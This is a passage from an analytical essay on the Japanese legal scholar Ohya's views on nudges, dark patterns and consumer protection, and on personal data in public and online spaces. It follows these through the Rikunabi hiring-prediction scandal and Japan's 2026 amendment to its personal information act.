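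Better design would not remove every problem, because people also act against their own judgement. Ohya's slides call this *akrasia*, the Greek term for weakness of will, and in the talk he offered his own weight and hangovers as evidence. Someone may know what would make him happy in the long run and still order another drink. This weakens the link between freedom and happiness more directly than overload does, because more information would not help him.

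### Can people choose to be helped?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people face too many choices to make all of them well, so they should concentrate on the ones they care about and accept help with the rest. This help is often a nudge, which changes how options are presented but leaves them all available. If a hamburger restaurant asks "Is salad all right?" instead of "Are fries all right?", more customers will eat salad, and anyone who wants fries can still have them.

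Somebody has to decide that salad is the better default. Sunstein justifies this decision on the grounds that people can choose whether to accept this kind of help, which Ohya calls a meta-choice. Ohya raises two objections, which he first published in his commentary on the Japanese edition of Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose*. First, people supposedly need help because they choose badly, so it is unclear why they should choose well when deciding whether to accept it. Second, if nudges work on ordinary choices, they should work on this one too, so a government could nudge people into agreeing to be nudged. Asking for consent to that earlier nudge leads to an infinite regress, because people could be nudged into giving that consent as well.

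The objection about ability is less damaging than it looks, because choosing help can be easier than doing without it. A person who can't compare forty insurance policies may be able to choose one adviser, and someone who drinks too much at parties may sensibly arrange a lift home before going out. Ohya conceded something like this in the discussion. He said that as a theorist he had to point out the regress, but that in practice people with fewer decisions to make will at some point be able to choose reasonably.

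The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Murooka, a behavioural economist on the panel, suggested asking people to choose between options presented as neutrally as possible, as when a form asks them to sign either for or against organ donation. He agreed that this could fail for financial products, where a seller can appear to offer a free choice while applying pressure. Even if a form is neutral, its designer still decides which options to list and when to ask. The form stops the regress only if people have reason to trust its designer or some way to correct them.

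Ohya also considered dropping the appeal to choice and saying instead that some things are good for everyone. Philosophers call this an objective list theory of well-being, as opposed to theories that identify happiness with pleasure or with getting what one wants. He said no one had ever persuaded him that such a list exists. But he thought that in practice legislators could adopt one democratically, and that most people would accept a list that included, for example, freedom from online harassment.

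He was more confident about preventing harm than about promoting good. He told Murooka that bad lives are more alike than good ones. The United Nations' Human Development Index distinguishes well enough between poorer countries at different stages of development, but its rankings of rich ones are unconvincing. Similarly, it should be easier to agree on typical rash mistakes and help people avoid them than to agree on how people should live.

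### Kinds of support

Ohya wants governments to identify what they are protecting before they decide how to intervene. They may be protecting a good result, such as a person's savings, or making sure that the person has really made a choice and not just acted in haste. His slides grade support by strength. A ban or compulsion is the strongest form, a default is milder, and a warning that asks people to confirm their decision is milder still. Support can come through legislation, rules that the government and platforms make together, or technology.

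Ohya likes a feature of Microsoft's browser that shows shoppers how a product's price has changed. Some sellers raise a price from 10,000 to 20,000 yen just before a sale, then advertise 50% off. The browser's graph reveals this and leaves the shopper free to buy. Stronger measures are more troublesome. Freezing cards after unusual purchases prevents some fraud, but banks also blocked all three of Ohya's cards when he was trying to replace his iPhone. A text message asking whether he had meant to buy it would have interfered less.

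His slides end with four tasks for consumer law in a broad sense:

- use tough rules, including criminal law, against businesses that set out to cheat people;
- allow and encourage good businesses to put things right after an "accident";
- prevent such accidents through better information and corporate governance;
- develop and spread technology that stops others from toying with consumers.

He left open how much of this the Consumer Affairs Agency should handle. The division suits dark patterns that arise from testing, because a firm that misled customers by accident can correct its page without being treated like a fraudster.

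According to the Consumer Commission's transcript, Ninomiya, a lawyer on the panel, asked Ohya about people who do not realise that they need help and so never ring an advice line. Ohya replied that help should come to them, for example as a browser warning just before they press the purchase button. Nakagawa, an AI researcher, objected that such warnings require somebody to watch what people do. Ohya answered that the browser could keep a person's activity on their own device and compare it with known fraud patterns supplied from outside. He said that stopping someone who saw the warning but still wanted to buy because the price was so low would take a strong restriction on conduct, and he doubted that the law should impose one on an ordinary adult without careful debate.

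### What the panel adopted

The panel met 25 times and completed its report in June 2025. Its chair, Okino, presented the report to the full Consumer Commission (2025) on 9 July. The panel recommended that consumer law assume every consumer is vulnerable in various ways, in addition to correcting the imbalance of information and bargaining power between consumers and businesses. It also wanted the law to cover dealings in which people provide information, time or attention instead of money, and to include specific rules for dark patterns. It called for public and private bodies to work together to drive out of the market any business that never intended to obey the law. The report provides a basis for later legislation but does not itself change any statute.

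The panel's priority for intervention was to help people make decisions they can recognise as their own, with support from others where necessary. It would also consider protecting people from serious and unacceptable results, though its June draft treats this protection more cautiously because it interferes with a person's aims. A footnote distinguishes paternalism about means, which forces people to take effective steps towards their own goals, from paternalism about ends, which replaces those goals.

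These are the panel's positions, and Ohya was one member among several. According to the Consumer Commission's *消費者法制度のパラダイムシフトに関する専門調査会（第24回）議事録* (2025), the minutes of the meeting on 23 May, he wanted the report to state exactly what lawyers had got wrong, which was to presume that a free decision was automatically rational and would therefore make people happy. The June draft describes the traditional view in almost exactly the words he proposed. He also argued that independence, or being left alone, had become separate from autonomy, or governing oneself. For example, a shopper can fail to carry out her own intentions even when nobody interferes with her.

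### Is this consistent with his attack on state paternalism?

A week earlier, in the Consumer Commission's *消費者法制度のパラダイムシフトに関する専門調査会（第23回）議事録* (2025), Ohya had described the panel's approach as a third way. He says that consumer protection was once very paternalistic and took little account of what the people concerned wanted, and that policymakers later left people to choose without asking whether their choices were effective. He argues that the state should now arrange how people decide so that they achieve what is in their interest and make the choices that are desirable for them.

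The wording is uncomfortably close to his account of Lenin, who also claimed to be realising the workers' own interests. The two cases differ in who decides which choice is desirable. The browser's makers assume that a shopper would rather not overpay, but the decision is hers, and if they are wrong she can ignore the price graph and buy. Lenin's workers could not overrule the party when it misjudged them. Although people cannot leave the state that promotes such warnings, they can dismiss the warnings themselves, so this kind of support meets both of Ohya's objections to social credit.

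Ohya did not reject all intervention in 2019 either. He named Sunstein's nudges as a sign that paternalism was becoming respectable again in the West, but he accepted that human rationality has limits. He warned that democracy would die if people stopped asking how far an intervention should go and why. In 2024 he tried to answer those questions by distinguishing between results and choices, and between bans, defaults and warnings.

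Defaults and democratically adopted values are harder to reconcile with Ohya's earlier position. Making salad the default helps a customer who wants to lose weight but can't resist fries. But if a customer has thought about it and prefers fries, officials have replaced his aim with their own, and the default works because many people won't bother to object. Ohya's preference for preventing harm does not resolve this, since the same default can be described as "preventing obesity" or "promoting health". A parliamentary vote makes the policy more legitimate than a party decree, but the state has still decided what the outvoted customer ought to want. To be consistent, Ohya would have to confine government defaults to cases where there is good evidence that people share the aim, and make refusal as easy as acceptance, but he has not said that he would.

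## Personal data in public and online spaces, and Japanese law

Ohya doubts that anyone should have full control over the information about them, although many critics of profiling want each person to control it. He gave his reasons in a short essay in February 2019, which begins with physical space and then applies the same reasoning to the internet.

### The public square

Ohya (2019), in *Two Implications of "Publicness"*, starts with a city square. Anyone may use it for a market stall, a street performance or a political speech, but nobody may rope off a corner and keep it. Each person's freedom to use the square therefore comes with a duty to tolerate other people's use. Ohya derives both the freedom and the duty from the equality of everyone in the square.

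Ohya says that Japanese law generally expects people to accept being looked at. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that police acted lawfully when they filmed a suspect on the street and in a pachinko parlour, a kind of gambling arcade, to compare him with a man on security-camera footage. In 2012 the Fukuoka High Court rejected a privacy claim over a Google Street View image of laundry on a balcony.

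Both rulings are narrower than this summary suggests. The Supreme Court also relied on the police having good reason to suspect the man and filming only what they needed to identify him. The Fukuoka court noted that the balcony took up a small part of the picture and that viewers could hardly tell what was hanging there. The Supreme Court had already recognised in 1969 a freedom not to have the police photograph one's face without good reason, even during a street demonstration. Japanese courts thus consider why somebody is filming and how much the images show, as well as where the person was.

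Ohya contrasts Japan with Europe. Swiss privacy officials once objected to dashboard cameras because drivers cannot get consent in advance from everyone they might film. French authorities have warned householders not to point a front-door camera at the pavement. The reasoning behind this also starts from openness: if a street is for everyone, it must be usable by people who don't want a camera on them. (Switzerland is outside the EU, and EU law is less absolute than these examples. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that data protection law covers a home camera aimed at the pavement, but accepted that protecting one's family and property may justify it.)

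Some people have good reasons for not wanting others to see them. One might tell a famous actor that being stared at comes with the career he chose, but nobody can say that to someone with a large facial scar who dreads going out.

Ohya suggests that human weakness used to ease this conflict. People can't shut their ears, but they often fail to pay attention, and they forget. They can also politely pretend not to hear, as bystanders in Japan did when a public telephone stood in the open. Western countries put the telephone in a box. Manners and forgetfulness no longer offer much protection, because a camera records whatever is in front of it and keeps the recording until somebody deletes it, and AI can now search the recordings quickly.

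The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2017, in a case about police who had secretly attached GPS trackers to vehicles. It held that such tracking requires a warrant, partly because it continuously records a person's movements, including visits to private places. The court distinguished this from watching or filming a car on a public road. A duty to tolerate being seen on each occasion therefore does not imply a duty to tolerate a complete record of one's movements.

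Surveillance can also make a public space worse for the people who use it openly. In *Privacy in Public*, the philosopher Titus Stahl defends limits on surveillance even of political speech, which speakers want others to hear. He argues that strategic surveillance can stop citizens from deliberating freely and so weaken democratic self-government. Ohya could accept this without giving up his starting point, because a square where people are afraid to speak is no longer fully open to them.

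### Purchases, reviews and promises

Ohya treats the internet as a public space in which people owe one another some tolerance, because what they do there involves others. He points out that buying a book online, talking on social media and visiting a page all involve a second party, though people tend to feel that these activities are "theirs". A bookshop, for example, has to know about an order to send the book. The purchase may also affect strangers, because the shop uses it to recommend books to customers with similar tastes.

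The recommendations are useful only because most customers buy things they really want. Reviews are easier to spoil. Ohya recalls that when Amazon let people review books they had not bought, some attacked the author's character and others, apparently hired to do so, posted empty praise. Restricting reviews to buyers helps, but the shop must then record who bought what.

He makes a similar argument about promises. Medieval merchants in the Mediterranean could trade without a strong state to enforce their contracts, because a merchant who cheated would find no new partners. This works only if people know who made a promise and remember whether he kept it. On many social networks, a cheat can abandon one account and open another. Reputation would also fail to deter cheating if people who broke contracts could freely demand the deletion of the evidence.

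Ohya concludes that the law should not treat information about a person as that person's exclusive property. He is also suspicious of people who enjoy services built on other people's data but refuse to give up their own.

The comparison with the square is weak. Roping off a corner takes away space that others could have used, but a customer who keeps her purchases private leaves other customers' data where it was and makes their recommendations only slightly worse. She is more like a visitor who uses the square without helping to clean it, which may be unfair but does not exclude anyone. A company that collects millions of people's records and lets nobody else use them is much more like the person who ropes off a corner, though Ohya directs his suspicion at individuals.

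His argument about trust also requires only limited records. Reputation needs a stable identity within a service and a reliable history of what happened there, but it doesn't need a single file that follows people everywhere. A shop can check that a reviewer bought the book without publishing her name, and a marketplace can record that a seller cheated without telling his landlord.

Other Japanese scholars share his doubts about ownership. Nozomi Yamada's study of data protection in private law, *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察* (2026), compares European and American approaches and finds that exclusive control does not fit personal data. In *プライバシー権の再構成*, a thesis on the right to privacy, Otonashi argues against the leading Japanese theory, which defines privacy as a right to control information about oneself. He would replace it with a right to have others handle that information properly. A customer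 could then object to improper uses of her purchase record without being able to veto every use. This right fits Ohya's arguments better than simple tolerance would, and it offers an answer to a question his essay leaves open.

### From a record to an inference

Suppose a woman buys three books about pregnancy. The shop needs to know the titles to send her the books, and may reasonably use them to improve its recommendations. It could also infer that she is pregnant and sell that inference to an employer. Does her duty to tolerate the record of her purchases extend to this use of it?

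Ohya's premises suggest that it does not. People in the square tolerate one another because each has the same freedom to use it. Other customers need the shop to process orders and perhaps to count which books sell together, but none of them needs it to tell an employer about this woman. The relationship is also one-sided, because she cannot see what the shop has inferred, whereas in a square she can see most of the people who see her. Ohya also stresses that profiling works on attributes that people cannot help revealing, so she never chose to make the pregnancy public.

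Japanese law gives extra protection to sensitive information such as beliefs, medical history and criminal records. Official guidelines exclude from this protection data that merely allow someone to infer such information, such as a record of buying or borrowing religious books. The rules for television are stricter. Yamamoto (2019), in *AI時代のプライバシーとデータ保護*, a paper on privacy in the age of AI, cites a 2017 guideline under which companies handling viewing histories should take care not to infer sensitive information from them. He calls it the first Japanese rule on profiling.

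### Is there a Japanese model?

In a 2019 interview for Keio University, Ohya compared three ways of helping individuals who cannot process all the information around them. In the American model, large technology companies look after people's interests. In the Chinese model, the state does so paternalistically. In the European model, individuals have strong legal rights so that they can keep control themselves. He was working with AI researchers on whether a Japanese model existed, and left the question open.

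His other arguments give him reasons to be dissatisfied with all three models. American companies do not answer to their users, and people cannot leave the Chinese state's system. The European model relies on people understanding and exercising their rights, which is hard for anyone already overloaded. He also doubted that countries could keep regulating information separately, since the internet crosses borders, and he expected the OECD to harmonise national AI guidelines. A Japanese model would therefore have to work with foreign ones.

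During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ohya told the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper that Japan was unlikely to copy Chinese surveillance, because Japanese records are kept in separate systems and the law restricts their use. He added that government use of data still needed rules centred on privacy.

This separation largely survives. Under My Number, the national identification system, each agency keeps its own records and requests particular items from others through a network. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the system, relying in part on legal limits on how officials may use the data. But parliament widened the permitted uses of the number that year, and in December 2024 the government stopped issuing ordinary health insurance cards and moved their function to the My Number card. Using one card for several purposes makes the databases behind it easier to link, though it does not merge them, so Ohya's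 reassurance now depends more on the law than on any practical obstacle.

### The Japanese data protection act

Japan's main law on personal data is the 2003 Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). Under Article 1, it aims to protect individuals' rights and interests while taking account of the usefulness of personal information. This aim is compatible with Ohya's view because it does not make individual control the goal.

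The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which oversees the Act, set out the main duties of businesses in *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (February 2025), slides on its regular review of the law. A business must:

- specify why it is using personal information, tell people or publish the purpose, and generally keep to it;
- generally get consent before giving personal data to a third party;
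- respond when people ask to see or correct their data, or to stop its use;
- avoid obtaining information by deception or using it in ways likely to encourage illegal or unjust acts;
- keep data accurate and secure, and supervise employees and contractors.

These duties cover profiling but are not specific to it. A company that analyses customers' behaviour must describe its purpose clearly enough for them to expect the analysis. It does not need a separate legal basis to draw inferences, and the Act has no equivalent of the European right concerning fully automated decisions. In 2014, the reviewers of an earlier reform left profiling for later study.

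### Rikunabi

The Rikunabi scandal of 2019 showed what these rules meant in practice. Rikunabi was one of the main websites Japanese students used to look for their first jobs. Its operator, Recruit Career, predicted how likely each student was to turn down a job offer and sold the predictions to employers. According to Toshiyuki Takeda's *リクナビ事案の概要と教育分野への示唆*, a paper on the case and its lessons for education, 38 companies bought the service. The PPC questioned Recruit Career in July and criticised its terms of use as hard for students to understand. The company ended the service that month, and the PPC issued a formal recommendation on 26 August.

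To make the predictions, Recruit Career used client firms' records of earlier applicants, including who had declined offers. It looked for browsing patterns on Rikunabi that were associated with declining offers, then searched for the same patterns among current students. It admitted that 7,983 students had not properly consented to the transfer of their data. The client firms had promised not to use the scores to decide whom to hire, but students had no way to check whether the firms kept that promise.

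Ohya's essay appeared six months before the Rikunabi scandal, so the scandal tests his argument on a case he did not choose. Part of his argument fits the case. Every visit to the site involved a second party, and students benefited when Recruit Career used other people's visits to suggest suitable jobs. Refusing any use of browsing data would have made the site worse for everyone.

But his argument about trust does not justify the predictions. A merchant loses his reputation because he has broken a promise, and the prospect of losing it encourages him to keep the next one. Recruit Career scored students who had broken no promise and often had not yet received an offer. Because the scores were secret, they could not encourage students to behave better. A labour market is also supposed to allow students to compare several offers and decline all but one.

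The remedies Ohya proposes for credit scores would have helped only partly. An auditor might have found the predictions equally accurate for men and women and certified them as neutral. Competition would not have helped much, because employers were the customers and would have chosen whichever score best predicted refusals. The students needed to know about the transfer and be able to stop it, which is a form of control over data.

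In an early version of the service, Recruit Career handled browsing data that it regarded as anonymous, although employers could connect the results to named applicants. Legislators addressed this loophole in 2020, and since April 2022 a company that passes on such data, knowing that the recipient will link it to individuals, has had to confirm that those individuals have consented. *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* (2026), an article in the *Japanese Journal of Labour Studies*, describes new methods available to employers: AI interviewers, systems that score applicants by comparison with a firm's past hiring decisions, and agencies that look for applicants' secret social media accounts.

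### Four kinds of risk

In late 2024 the PPC interviewed 11 experts and 17 organisations about what the Act should protect people from. Its summary of the hearings, *ヒアリングの概要について* (2024), lists four risks: that others will evaluate and select people using their data, approach them directly, learn what they want to keep secret, or leave them unable to control their data. Ohya was not one of the experts and has not sorted his arguments by these risks, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation.

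Ohya has written most about evaluation. He accepts evaluation by companies that compete and submit to audits, but rejects a universal score from the state. His work on dark patterns deals with the risk of companies approaching people directly, since a company that knows a customer's weaknesses can design its offers around them. On secrets, he expects people to tolerate being seen, but recognises that machines have changed what being seen involves. He has the least sympathy for the complaint that people cannot control their data, at least when they want control for its own sake.

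Some people at the hearings ranked the risks similarly. They thought a data protection law should deal mainly with evaluation and treat the other three risks as secondary. Others argued for the position Ohya attacks, that personal data belong to the individual, who should be able to permit or refuse every use.

The hearings also produced a distinction missing from his essay. A right to be involved in decisions about one's data can be valuable in itself or as a way of making companies behave. His criticism of ownership does not undermine the second reason, because Rikunabi's students could benefit from a chance to object without owning their browsing histories. But participants broadly agreed that individuals know too little and have too little bargaining power to improve companies' conduct by themselves. Like Ohya's overload argument, this supports supervision by regulators and independent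 experts.

Many participants wanted the Act to regulate profiling itself. Some suggested banning certain uses, such as producing sensitive information or exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. The first ban would apply to the bookshop that infers a pregnancy, whatever its terms of use.

### The 2026 amendment

On 7 April 2026, the Cabinet approved a bill to amend the Act. Parliament passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). Most of it is not yet in force. The government must choose a starting date within two years of promulgation, by July 2028, though some provisions on penalties begin on 17 January 2027.

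In *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) describes the amendment as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit. Companies will find it easier to obtain data for some purposes, and the PPC will have more power to punish misuse. The amendment contains no general rule on profiling.

The most disputed change is an exception for statistical processing, which also covers some AI development. Businesses normally need consent to collect sensitive information or share personal data. The exception lets them share data and collect already public sensitive information without consent, provided they use it only to produce statistics or AI models that no longer correspond to particular individuals. The PPC explains in its plans for the detailed rules (October 2026) that these businesses must publish who is involved and what they are making. Companies sharing data need a written agreement,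 and the recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass them on. It must also keep them secure, prevent anyone from restoring the originals, and delete what it no longer needs.

Watanabe reports that parliament mainly debated whether this should extend to medical histories with names and addresses attached. Some commenters on the PPC's proposals had feared that patients would stop trusting their doctors. According to the PPC's April 2025 summary of opinions, others accepted the exception only as part of a package with fines and lawsuits by consumer groups.

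Parliament adopted only half of that package. The PPC will be able to fine companies for the first time. According to Hirokazu Yoshida (2026), a security specialist at the company CloudNative, the fines cover improper use, improper acquisition, illegal transfers to third parties and violations of the statistical exception, but not poor security, even if it leads to a leak. The Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026), citing Japan's Kyodo News, reports that the fines apply to the misuse of data about more than 1,000 people. Recruit Career's transfers would have passed that threshold.

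In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview with *Business Lawyers*, the administrative lawyer Katsuya Uga regrets that the law does not include group lawsuits, but he welcomes the stronger enforcement. The PPC had issued only one emergency order in about twenty years because the legal conditions were so strict, and the amendment relaxes them. Stronger enforcement matters for Ohya's position because people who give up some control over their data need somebody else to act when a company abuses it.

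The rules on face data are closest to Ohya's worry about the machine's eye. In April 2025 the PPC said that companies can easily collect facial measurements without people noticing, and that because faces hardly change, cameras in several places can track someone almost indefinitely. It proposed that companies should have to announce that they use such data, and that people should be able to ask a company to stop using it even if the company has broken no law. The amendment introduces special rules for such data. They don't cover ordinary photographs, so a tourist can still photograph a crowded square.

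The statistical exception comes closer to Ohya's idea that people should let others benefit from their data. Suppose hospitals share patient records to train a model that estimates the risk of depression. Patients lose little if nobody can trace the model back to them, and future patients may gain. But an insurer could later apply the model to a customer whose records were never in the training data. The exception would not cover that use of her data. The ordinary rules would apply, and they give limited protection against inference. When the upper house committee approved the bill, it asked the government to take full account of the risk that AI models will infer sensitive information about people. The PPC is still drafting the detailed rules.
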